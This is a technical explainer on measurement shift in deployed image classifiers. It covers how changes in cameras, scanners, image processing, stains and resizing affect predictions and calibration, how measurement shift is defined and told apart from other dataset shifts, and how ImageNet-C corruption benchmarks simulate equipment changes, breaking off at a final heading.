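# Measurement shift in deployed image classifiers: what happens when the camera, scanner or image processing changes

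## How a camera or scanner feeds an image classifier

A software upgrade to the mammography machines in a Scottish breast screening programme roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI system would have recalled for further tests. The system is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "recall" and "no recall". A classifier learns from labelled example pictures, which all come from particular equipment with its own settings and software. A measurement shift occurs when the equipment or software changes after training but the things in the pictures and the meaning of the labels stay the same. A dozen or so steps lie between the scene and the prediction, and whoever runs the classifier has no control over most of them.

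### From the scene to the sensor

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides taking a picture into four steps: light reaches the camera, a sensor turns it into an electrical signal, a processor works on the signal, and the result becomes an image. Later processing cannot recover what the sensor failed to register. The strength, direction and colour of the light all affect the picture, so a factory that replaces the lamps over its inspection line changes every image its classifier receives from then on.

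The lens comes next, and no lens reproduces a point of light as a perfect point. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, writes the recorded value at pixel $n$ as

$$I[n] = (I^{\text{scene}} * h)(n), \qquad h = h_{\text{lens}} * h_{\text{pixel}}$$

where the star stands for convolution, a sliding weighted average. Each pixel thus holds an average of a small patch of the scene. The weights $h$, which opticians call the point spread function, combine the blur of the lens with the averaging over the pixel's own area. A new lens brings new weights, so the same edge comes out softer or crisper.

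Focal length also matters because it determines how many pixels fall on the object. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, photographed 20 printed pictures at two zoom settings. With automatic exposure, going from 28 mm to 70 mm raised the average accuracy of 12 classifier configurations from 54% to 61%. Printing the pictures larger and staying at 28 mm raised it to 86%. The sample is small, but the differences are large, and many people would not think to record the focal length. It is easy to overlook on phones because most now have several camera modules with different focal lengths.

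The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which convert light into electrical charge. A red, green or blue filter covers each photodiode, and the filters' exact response depends on the sensor's make and model (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues' 2021 survey, *Mobile Computational Photography*). A phone sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 mm, against 36 by 24 mm in many large cameras, and typically distinguishes 1,024 levels of brightness per pixel, where a large camera distinguishes 4,096 or more. The small sensor collects less light, so the phone has to amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. Replacing one phone with another can change the filter response, sensor size, number of brightness levels and noise together.

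Some noise is unavoidable because light arrives in discrete particles, and very small differences between photos can change a prediction. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) describes two photos of a water bottle taken moments apart with the same phone on a fixed mount. MobileNetV2, a small classifier built for phones, labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Any comparison between two devices has to allow for the disagreement that already occurs within one device.

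Photographers control the amount of recorded light through a few exposure settings:

- **ISO** sets how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal, so a higher value gives a brighter and noisier picture.
- **Shutter speed** is the length of time for which the sensor collects light, and a longer time brightens the picture but blurs anything that moves.
- **Aperture** is the size of the lens opening, and a wider one lets in more light but keeps a narrower range of distances in focus.
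- **Auto exposure** is the camera function that picks these settings from the brightness of the scene.

Most phones have a fixed aperture, so their auto exposure adjusts only ISO and shutter speed. Manufacturers tune it to please human viewers, and Baek and colleagues point out that the settings people prefer may not be the best for a model. Revising the auto exposure routine changes the brightness, noise and blur of new pictures even if the camera never moves.

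### Processing inside the camera

A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, turns the sensor's raw signal into a photograph within milliseconds. It first corrects for faulty photodiodes and for the darkening that lenses cause towards the corners. Because each photodiode records only one colour, the chip then estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, produces two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photo.

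The chip then corrects the white balance by estimating the colour of the light and dividing each colour channel by the estimate for that channel, so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp. Further tables adjust the colours to suit the manufacturer's preferences, and tone mapping compresses the sensor's wide range of brightness into the narrower range of a normal image file. Noise reduction smooths out random speckle but, if too strong, also removes fine detail. Sharpening exaggerates edges. Many phones also merge a rapid burst of frames into one picture. Google's HDR+, for example, combines two to eight frames.

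Most of these routines are trade secrets. According to Delbracio and colleagues, two manufacturers may tune the same processing chip differently, and a single manufacturer may sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. The model name is therefore weak evidence that two cameras produce the same pictures. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (Brown, 2025) describes recent systems that replace the whole sequence with a single neural network trained for one camera. Retraining that network could alter colour, noise and sharpness at once.

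A software update can change a camera's pictures without any new hardware. In April 2026 the phone maker Nothing (2026) published the list of changes in an update for its Phone (4a). The update made auto exposure steadier in front-camera recordings, evened out the brightness of rear-camera portraits and "refined" the rendering of colour. These are improvements for the owner, but a classifier trained on pictures from before the update now receives different-looking pictures, as it would if the camera had been replaced.

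The effect of image processing is hard to measure on real phones because manufacturers do not give access to the full sequence of steps. Cidon and colleagues instead converted the same raw photos with two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, and gave both versions to the same classifier. Accuracy was 54.8% on the ImageMagick versions and 50.0% on the Photoshop versions. Instability, their term for the share of photos classified correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other, was 14%. Phones process photos on their own chips, not with these desktop programs, so the results give only a rough idea of the size of the effect on phones.

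*Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson, 2017) tested vision programs with image processing stages switched off one at a time. Removing most stages made little difference. Without one of the colour stages, for example, a classifier's error rose only from 6.3% to 6.6%. The main exceptions were demosaicing and the compression of brightness values. However, the neural networks in the study could adapt to the altered pictures through retraining, which a deployed classifier does not get. The result therefore shows that the useful information survives without most of the processing, but not that a model trained on one kind of processing will work well with another.

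### From the stored file to the classifier's input

The camera then compresses the picture, usually as a JPEG file, which discards some fine detail. An app developer who lowers the JPEG quality to save bandwidth therefore changes the classifier's input. Cidon and colleagues saved the same photos at three JPEG quality levels and found that accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%. But 7.6% of the photos were classified correctly at one level and incorrectly at another. The figure was 9.7% across four file formats.

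Software has to unpack the file into pixels before the classifier can use it, and software libraries do this slightly differently, partly because some take mathematical shortcuts for speed. When Cidon and colleagues classified identical JPEG files on five phones, two of the phones disagreed with the other three on 0.64% of the pictures. The disagreement disappeared when the files were in PNG format, which loses no detail. This suggests that the cause was how the phones unpacked JPEGs rather than their processors.

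Resizing has a larger effect. Many classifiers accept only one input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software must shrink the photo, which it can do in many ways. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of such mismatches between training and deployment, tested ResNet-50, a standard network, after training it on pictures that one library had shrunk by the "bilinear" method, which takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. The network scored 76.6% when the same routine shrank the test pictures, and 72.2% when a cruder method that copies the nearest pixel was used instead. Using a different library's bilinear method lowered the score by 1.2 percentage points. Shocher shows that with common resizing routines, shrinking a picture to half size twice generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter in one go.

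A careless choice of resizing method can do much more harm than these losses of a few points. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports on a model that measures fetal heads in ultrasound images. The model outputs a length rather than a class, but its images also need resizing. On images from a low-cost handheld probe, forcing each image into the required shape squashed the heads, and the model measured every one as too small, with a mean error of 49 mm. Adding blank borders to preserve the image's proportions reduced the mean error to 17 mm. Without this comparison, the whole error would have been attributed to the new probe. Resizing explained only part of it, however, because a 6.9-fold gap between the devices remained even with the best preparation.

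### The same chain in medicine

In hospitals, a scanner takes the place of the camera, and an imaging protocol, the agreed procedure for taking the picture, specifies details such as the views and the machine's settings. Equipment varies widely even within one specialty. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of the retina from devices ranging from high-quality scanners to mobile phones.

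In pathology, the study of diseased tissue, laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with dyes to make the cells visible, then digitise the slices with a slide scanner. Dye recipes differ between laboratories, and scanners differ in optics, resolution, compression and software. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that even large general-purpose pathology models have scanner bias, meaning that their output for the same piece of tissue can vary with the scanner.

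The public dataset PLISM lets researchers separate the effects of the stain from those of the scanner. It contains 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and digitised on seven scanners, in every combination. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses it to test how scanners and stains affect a model's internal workings.

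### From pixels to a prediction

A modern classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier head. The feature extractor is by far the larger, with many layers that turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features. Ideally, the features depend on what is in the picture and not on how it was taken. The head is the final layer, which computes a score for each class by multiplying the features by learned weights and adding the results.

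The PLISM test examines the first part, which computes the features. It takes a small tile of tissue recorded in one way and searches 256 tiles recorded in another way for the one with the most similar features. If the equipment did not affect the features, the best match would always be the same spot of tissue. Seven widely used pathology models found the right tile 75% to 98% of the time across scanners and 56% to 83% of the time across stains. The stain comparison is somewhat unfair because each stain needs its own slice, and neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells. The scanner comparison avoids this problem by using the same physical slice. When the equipment changes, the head still applies the weights it learned from the old features to the new ones.

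A function called softmax converts the scores $s_1, \dots, s_C$ for the $C$ classes into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{s_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose three classes get scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier then predicts the first class with 67% confidence. If a new camera slightly changes the features so that the scores become 1.5, 1.3 and 0, the prediction stays the same but the confidence drops to 49%. Other small changes to the features would raise the confidence or change the prediction.

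Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can stay about the same after a change of equipment even when the classifier gets different images wrong. In the main experiment of Cidon and colleagues, five phones photographed the same pictures on a screen, and accuracy was similar on all of them, between 59% and 64%. Still, for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the classifier was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other, so the phones differed mostly in which pictures were misclassified.

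Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are correct. This matters wherever people act on the number, for example by sending only doubtful cases to a doctor. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the $N$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

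$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take a classifier that makes 200 predictions. Of the 100 with 90% confidence, 70 are correct, and of the 100 with 60% confidence, 60 are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.20 and the second has none, so

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.70 - 0.90| + \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.10$$

The single ECE value does not show that all of the error is in the most confident predictions, which people are least likely to double-check. It also does not show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident, since both kinds can have the same ECE.

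The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Roschewitz and colleagues stress both this weakness and the measure's sensitivity to small test sets. If 80 of the 60%-confidence predictions in the example were correct instead, the ECE would be 0.20 with two bins. With all 200 predictions in one bin, it would be zero, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 75% and the two errors would cancel. Some researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. For each picture, the squared differences between each class's probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) are added up. The score is the average of these sums over all pictures.

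## What counts as a measurement shift

Anyone who runs a classifier needs to tell a measurement shift from other changes, such as an ageing patient population or a new grading rule, because a correction that works for one can make another worse. Researchers define measurement shift either causally, by what changed, or functionally, by whether a particular repair would work. Some cases that matter in practice meet one definition but not the other.

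### Two definitions

Storkey (2009), in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, describes "domain shift" as a change in the measurement system or the method of description. For example, the same length is a different number in inches than in metres. Storkey supposes an underlying quantity $x_0$ that nobody observes. The available data are $x = f(x_0)$, and the map $f$ can differ between training and use. The answer $y$ depends on $x_0$ in a fixed way, but its relation to the observed $x$ changes when $f$ does.

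His photographic example is gamma correction, a curve that brightens or darkens the middle tones of a picture. Two cameras may apply different curves to similar scenes. One can estimate the difference without labels by adjusting the curve until both photos have the same distribution of pixel values. This works only if the scenes are similar. If one photo shows snow and the other a forest, the procedure would wrongly correct for a real difference between the scenes.

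*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) brought the idea into medicine. It treats the image $X$ as an imperfect measurement of the patient's true anatomy $Z$, and defines an acquisition shift as a change in $P(X \mid Z)$, the probability of getting a particular image from a particular anatomy. Its examples are changes of scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol and modality (the kind of imaging, such as CT or MRI). This causal definition applies however large the change is and whichever model receives the images.

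The term "measurement shift" comes from Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*. They write the image as

$$X = m_E(L)$$

where $L$ describes the scene (the shape, appearance and pose of the objects), $E$ stands for the environment, including the lighting and the camera, and $m_E$ is the process that turns the scene into an image. So far this is Storkey's $f$ in new notation, and it fits many kinds of domain shift. Eastwood and colleagues then add a condition: a change is a measurement shift if restoring the source features is enough to restore the model's performance. This is the functional definition.

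Let $g_s$ be the feature extractor from training, and let $m_s$ and $m_t$ be the recording processes before and after the change. Restoring the features means finding a new extractor $g_t$ such that

$$g_t(m_t(L)) = g_s(m_s(L)) \quad \text{for every } L.$$

The classifier head can then stay as it is, because it receives the same features as before. But if the new equipment produces identical images of two things that used to have different features, no $g_t$ can give both their old features back, so the equation cannot hold.

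Under the causal definition, a maintenance log is often enough to establish an acquisition shift without testing a model. The functional definition is harder to apply because it requires an attempt at repair, and a failed attempt may mean either that the features were beyond recovery or that the method was too weak. The causal definition is therefore better for naming a change, and the functional one for deciding whether a repair is worth trying. The two can disagree about a switch from CT to MRI. It counts as an acquisition shift, but CT and MRI measure different physical properties of the body, so the old features may have no counterpart in the new images.

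### Which part of the data changes

To separate measurement shift from other changes, one first has to know where the labels come from. Castro and colleagues propose a simple test: would the label have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand? A biopsy result would not. The disease affects the anatomy, and the anatomy affects the image. A doctor's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" from looking at a picture could well have been different, so in that case the image determines the label. The two situations give two ways of splitting the joint probability of image, label and anatomy:

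$$\text{biopsy:}\quad P(X,Y,Z) = P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Z)$$

$$\text{verdict by eye:}\quad P(X,Y,Z) = P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

Each factor can change while the others stay fixed, and each such change has its own name.

| Shift | What changes | Source of the labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement shift (acquisition shift) | $P(X \mid Z)$ | either | a new scanner or protocol |
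| Population shift | $P(Z)$ | the image | older patients |
| Concept shift (annotation shift) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | the image | a new grading policy |
| Label shift (prevalence shift) | $P(Y)$ | the thing itself | a higher share of sick patients |
| Manifestation shift | $P(Z \mid Y)$ | the thing itself | a disease that alters the anatomy differently |

The remedies differ as well. After a population shift, the model remains valid in principle, provided its training data covered patients like the new ones. Label shift requires adjusting for the new class proportions, which is easy if they are known, for example from an epidemiological study. Concept shift may require relabelling some of the data. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct a manifestation shift without strong assumptions about its form. For acquisition shifts, they point to methods that standardise the images or extract features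 that do not depend on the scanner.

Including the unseen anatomy $Z$ makes these distinctions possible. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) works without it and uses the term "conditional shift" for any change in $P(X \mid Y)$, the appearance of each class. Its examples include both differences between scanners and differences in how a disease appears in different populations. With biopsy labels,

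$$P(X \mid Y) = \sum_Z P(X \mid Z)\,P(Z \mid Y)$$

so a change in either factor on the right changes the left side. Suppose the tumours in a hospital's images start to look paler. The cause could be a new scanner, or it could be that doctors now find tumours at an earlier stage. Darkening the images would fix the scanner problem, but in the other case it would erase a real medical difference.

### Why a new camera is usually not a covariate shift

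Many papers class a change of equipment as a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes but the probability of each label given an input, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. Baek and colleagues use the term in their title for changes in light and camera settings. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count acquisition shift as covariate shift because it directly affects how images look. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, reason similarly that equipment affects the image and the image is the covariate. These arguments show that $P(X)$ changes, but a covariate shift also requires $P(Y \mid X)$ to stay the same.

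That requirement can fail in a simple case. Suppose a camera reduces each item to one brightness reading. Class A items read 100 and class B items read 150, so the classifier learns to answer A below 125 and B above it. A replacement camera reads 50 higher, so class A items now read 150, class B items read 200, and the classifier always answers B. A reading of 150 used to guarantee class B and now guarantees class A, which is the largest possible change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Yet simply subtracting 50 from each new reading makes the old classifier work perfectly again.

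Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, would not help here. It retrains the model with each training example weighted by $p_{\text{target}}(x)/p_{\text{source}}(x)$, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. The training examples at 100 get a weight of zero because the new camera never produces that reading. The examples at 150 get a weight of one if both classes are equally common. They all belong to class B, so the retrained classifier still predicts B every time.

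Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same point with a fictional example in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. A model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performs well at one hospital and badly at another. Investigators see that the input data differ and try importance weighting, with little success. They then notice that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different data for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

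The argument depends on some overlap between old and new readings. If the new camera read 200 higher, the classes would read 300 and 350. Those values never occurred in training, so no reading would indicate one class on the old camera and another on the new one. Calling the change a covariate shift would then involve no contradiction, although importance weighting would have no training examples at those values. Ordinary photographs are often closer to this situation. A yellow-tinted photo of a dog still clearly shows a dog, and the old camera is very unlikely to have produced the same pixels from a cat. Loosely calling the change a covariate shift does little harm there. It is riskier where the label depends on fine differences in shade or texture, as it often does in medicine, because new processing could make healthy tissue look as diseased tissue did before.

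Dombrowski and colleagues restrict covariate shift to tasks in which the image determines the label. When the label determines the image, as it does when labels come from biopsies, they define concept shift as a change in $P(X \mid Y)$ with constant class proportions. A new scanner would then cause concept shift in any task with biopsy labels, even though the definition of the disease has not changed.

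Some camera changes cannot be corrected because they remove the information that separates the classes. Suppose class A reads 100 and class B reads 150 on the old camera. If the new camera adds 100 to each reading and saturates at 180, recording anything brighter as 180, both classes read 180. All the images are then identical, and no change to the images or the model can separate the classes. If the camera adds only 60, class B still saturates at 180, but class A reads 160, so a threshold of 170 separates them perfectly. The classes merge once the camera adds 80 or more. All these changes are acquisition shifts, but only those that add less than 80 are measurement shifts in the functional sense.

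Mistaking one type of shift for another can lead to the wrong correction. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a change in the images can affect a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease prevalence, and warn that correcting for label shift when the images have changed can badly damage calibration. In the example with an offset of 50, the classifier answers B every time, so a method that corrects for label shift would estimate the prevalence of class A as zero. In the Scottish screening programme, someone who looked only at the tripled recall rate might have suspected a rise in cancer. Conversely, making images from different scanners look alike does not correct for a change in prevalence.

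### Hard cases

**Overexposure** resembles the saturation example, except that it usually affects some parts of a picture more than others. Baek and colleagues photographed pictures on a screen with many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, and some of the photos lost essential visual features. The causal definition covers all the photos, because only the recording conditions differed. The functional definition covers only those that kept enough detail to be repaired. A repair method's average accuracy on such data is hard to interpret, because it doesn't separate photos that the method failed to repair from photos that no method could repair.

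**Lighting and weather** count as measurement shifts for Eastwood and colleagues, who give the example of self-driving cars. Storkey also included lighting. Under the causal definition, whether they count depends on what belongs to $Z$. In medicine $Z$ is the anatomy, but outdoors somebody has to decide whether the light is part of the scene or part of the recording. Baek and colleagues distinguish composition (which objects are present and how they are arranged), environment (the light, including its scattering by dust or smoke) and camera sensor. If $Z$ is only the composition, a change of light is a measurement shift. This is the natural choice of $Z$ for an inspection line, where the lamp is part of the equipment, as the camera is.

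Some effects of weather are measurement shifts and others are not. Fog makes the same pedestrian look fainter, which fits the definition as long as the pedestrian remains visible. Snow also changes the scene itself by covering lane markings, putting people in thick coats and keeping cyclists at home. Adjusting the image will not undo those changes.

**Tissue stains** belong to the measurement if $Z$ is the patient's anatomy, because staining comes after $Z$, even though the dye changes the slice of tissue itself before it reaches the scanner. Eastwood and colleagues also count differences in staining technique as measurement shift. The functional definition also requires the new stain to show the structures on which the old features depended. A weak stain that makes two kinds of cell look alike has the same effect as a saturated camera.

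**Moving a model to a new hospital** usually changes several things at once. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained to outline brain tumours on scans from a 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of older patients. In everyday use, the scans come from 1.5-tesla machines, which have a weaker magnet and give images of different quality, and the patients have a different spread of ages. The change of scanner causes an acquisition shift, and the change in ages causes a population shift because age affects the size and appearance of the brain and the mix of tumour types. Correcting the images addresses only the acquisition shift. Butler and colleagues consider such joint shifts more common than not in healthcare.

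Eastwood and colleagues use Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph node slides from several hospitals, as their real-world example of measurement shift. The hospitals differ in staining and scanning, but they also have different patients. With all the available target images, the best of their own methods averaged just under 90% accuracy at four new hospitals, compared with 99.3% at the original one. The remaining gap could come from a weakness of the method, lost information or differences between the patients. The dataset is therefore good evidence about moving a classifier to a new hospital, but weaker evidence about changing only the scanner.

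**Labels that people assign by looking at the image** can change when the camera does. Suppose that, in the camera example, an inspector looks at each picture and writes "dark" for a reading below 125 and "bright" for one above it, and these labels replace the item properties A and B. After the new camera adds 50, both the inspector and the classifier call every picture bright, so the classifier is still always right. Subtracting 50 would make it disagree with the inspector on half the pictures. $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed, so this is a covariate shift in the strict sense. It is also an acquisition shift, because the same items now have different pictures.

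The classifier's perfect score does not tell a factory what it wants to know about the items themselves. An evaluation after an equipment change therefore needs labels that do not depend on the new images, such as biopsy results, or at least labels carried over from the old images. If the inspector learns to allow for the new camera's brightness, the same image will receive a different label, and there will be a concept shift as well as an acquisition shift. Labels from written radiology reports are harder to categorize, since the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

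**Filtering by image quality** can produce a mismatch even when the equipment stays the same. If researchers remove noisy or low-contrast scans from the training data, the deployed model will receive kinds of images it wasn't trained on. Castro and colleagues compare this to acquisition shift but classify it separately as sample selection, because the filter acts on finished images and doesn't change how the scanner produces them. If the decision to keep a scan depends only on the image, $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, so this too is a covariate shift in the strict sense.

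The two definitions differ most on **shortcuts**. Suppose a hospital scans patients with suspected cancer on one machine and everyone else on another. A model can then do well in training by recognising the machine. Image features do contain this kind of information. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity between two pictures' features depends on the camera model and JPEG compression as well as on what the pictures show. Butler and colleagues discuss a similar problem with skin photographs. Doctors sometimes draw markings around suspicious spots, so a model may learn to associate the ink with cancer and then fail in clinics with different marking practices.

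Now the hospital replaces both machines with a single new scanner. This is an acquisition shift, because the same anatomy now yields a different image. But restoring the old features would not work, because they included traces of the old machine. The new images contain no information about which machine a patient would have gone to, except perhaps the signs of cancer that the model never learned to use. Another model, trained on the same patients but without the shortcut, might need only a simple brightness adjustment. Under the functional definition, the same equipment change can therefore be a measurement shift for one model and not for another.

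### Why Eastwood and colleagues exclude two common benchmarks

Shortcuts and changes of meaning are also why Eastwood and colleagues exclude Office-31 and VisDA-C, two common tests of how well a model adapts to new images. In Office-31, a set of office-object pictures, the class "desk chair" covers very different things in the source and target images, so a perfect copy of the source features would describe the wrong kind of chair. This is a concept shift, and the model needs new features.

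In VisDA-C the usual task is to train on computer-generated images and classify real ones. The generated images for the class "person" show only two artificial people, from different angles and in different light. A model can learn peculiarities of these two figures that real photographs do not contain, without learning anything general about the human shape. Training on real photographs and classifying generated images has a similar problem, because models trained on real photographs tend to rely on textures that the generated images lack. VisDA-C also does not meet the causal definition, since a rendered figure and a real person are not two recordings of the same thing.

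Eastwood and colleagues support the exclusion by noting that existing methods fail on VisDA-C unless the model has first learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Researchers normally start with such a model, fine-tune it carefully on the generated images and then adapt it to the real ones. The failure without ImageNet suggests that much of the methods' success comes from recombining general features, not from recovering anything the model learned from the generated images.

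The exclusion also favours Eastwood and colleagues' own method, which keeps the classifier head fixed and would be at a disadvantage wherever a model needs new features. However, they do report results on VisDA-C in an appendix, and the distinction holds whoever it favours. Scores on Office-31 or VisDA-C, whether high or low, are poor evidence of whether a method can cope with a new camera.

A benchmark that isolates the effect of the recording process needs two images of the same scene $L$, one from each process being compared. Eastwood and colleagues obtain such pairs for handwritten characters by digitally altering stored images, which guarantees that the character and its label stay the same.

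## Digital corruptions used to simulate equipment changes

Altering stored images is also the usual way to test classifiers of photographs. A corruption is a digital alteration, such as noise or blur, that imitates poorer recording conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the best-known test set, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, which show objects from 1,000 classes. Each image therefore has 75 altered versions with the same label. Such tests are inexpensive, and anyone can repeat them. Their weakness is that they alter a finished picture, whereas a new camera changes how the picture is formed.

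### How the corruptions work

Hendrycks and Dietterich sort their 15 corruptions into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the particle nature of light, and impulse noise imitates bit errors by setting scattered values to their minimum or maximum.
- **Blur:** The four types imitate a lens out of focus, a pane of frosted glass, a camera that moves quickly, and a camera that rushes towards the object.
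- **Weather:** This group contains snow, fog, frost on a lens or window, and brightness, which varies with daylight.
- **Digital:** The last group contains contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture.

The machine-learning library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the original code, which shows how strong the corruptions are. At ImageNet size, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise rises from 8% of the full brightness range at severity 1 to 38% at severity 5. JPEG quality falls from 25 to 7, far below what a camera would normally use. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same idea to 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with 10 and 100 classes. Their settings are weaker (Gaussian noise reaches only 10%), so the strength of a "severity 3" corruption depends on the test set.

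Contrast has one of the simplest formulas. For a colour value $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$x' = \text{clip}\bigl((x-\mu)\,c + \mu,\ 0,\ 1\bigr)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of that colour channel over the whole picture, and "clip" replaces anything below 0 or above 1 with the nearest limit. The factor $c$ is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, depending on the severity. Take a picture with only four pixels, whose values on the usual scale from 0 to 255 are 51, 102, 153 and 204. Their average is 127.5, and the formula pulls each value towards it:

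| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 102 | 153 | 204 |
| Severity 1 ($c = 0.4$) | 97 | 117 | 138 | 158 |
| Severity 5 ($c = 0.05$) | 124 | 126 | 129 | 131 |

Rounding prevents anyone who knows $c$ from undoing the change exactly. Image files store whole numbers, so at severity 5 about 20 neighbouring original levels become one. Reversing the formula turns the first pixel's 124 into 57.5 instead of 51. Faint textures may be lost this way, though strong edges survive. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which can remove a little more detail.

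Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. They provide four extra types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

### The mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

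$$\text{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 types. Suppose a classifier's error rates under fog are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The sums are 200 and 350, so the corruption error is 57%. This is easy to misread as an error rate, but it only means that the classifier makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet.

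A low mCE can simply reflect a classifier that was better to begin with. The relative version therefore subtracts each model's error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\bigr)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\bigr)}$$

If the clean error rates in the example are 10% and 40%, both sums come to 150 and the relative corruption error is 100%, meaning that fog raised the better classifier's error as much as AlexNet's. Among real networks, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%, so its accuracy fell slightly more than AlexNet's. Somebody about to replace a camera wants to know how much performance will drop, and the relative figure comes closer to measuring that.

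Both averages give snow and elastic stretching the same weight as noise. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass, a difference that a single mCE does not show. A hospital that expects a noisier scanner should look at the noise results alone.

### Which corruptions resemble a change of equipment

The original four groups do not separate equipment changes from other causes. For example, brightness is in the weather group, but a new auto exposure routine can also change it. The table below sorts the corruptions by what they imitate and applies the two definitions of measurement shift.

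| What it imitates | Corruptions | Causal definition (only the recording changes) | Functional definition (restoring the old features is enough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | the three noises; defocus, motion and zoom blur; brightness; contrast; pixelation; JPEG | met | met while enough detail survives |
| Weather or an obstacle | snow, fog, frost, frosted glass | depends on whether the weather or obstacle counts as part of the scene | met while the object stays visible |
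| Geometry | elastic transformation | met if the equipment causes the distortion | doubtful, because each picture gets a different distortion |

All 15 corruptions literally meet the causal definition, because the software changes the picture, not the photographed object. The table instead shows whether the corresponding real event would change only the picture. Real snow, for example, also changes the scene.

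Noise does not fit the functional definition exactly, because it produces a different image of the same scene each time. The restored features can only approximate the old ones, and the match gets worse as the noise grows. At the highest severity, some images may be impossible to restore. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for editing a model's internal features, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object.

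Eastwood and colleagues treat common corruptions as one of several kinds of measurement shift. They point out that a different tissue stain cannot be described as simple noise or blur. Corruption tests therefore cover only some of the shifts that can occur when a laboratory or hospital changes its procedures.

### Handwritten digits and characters

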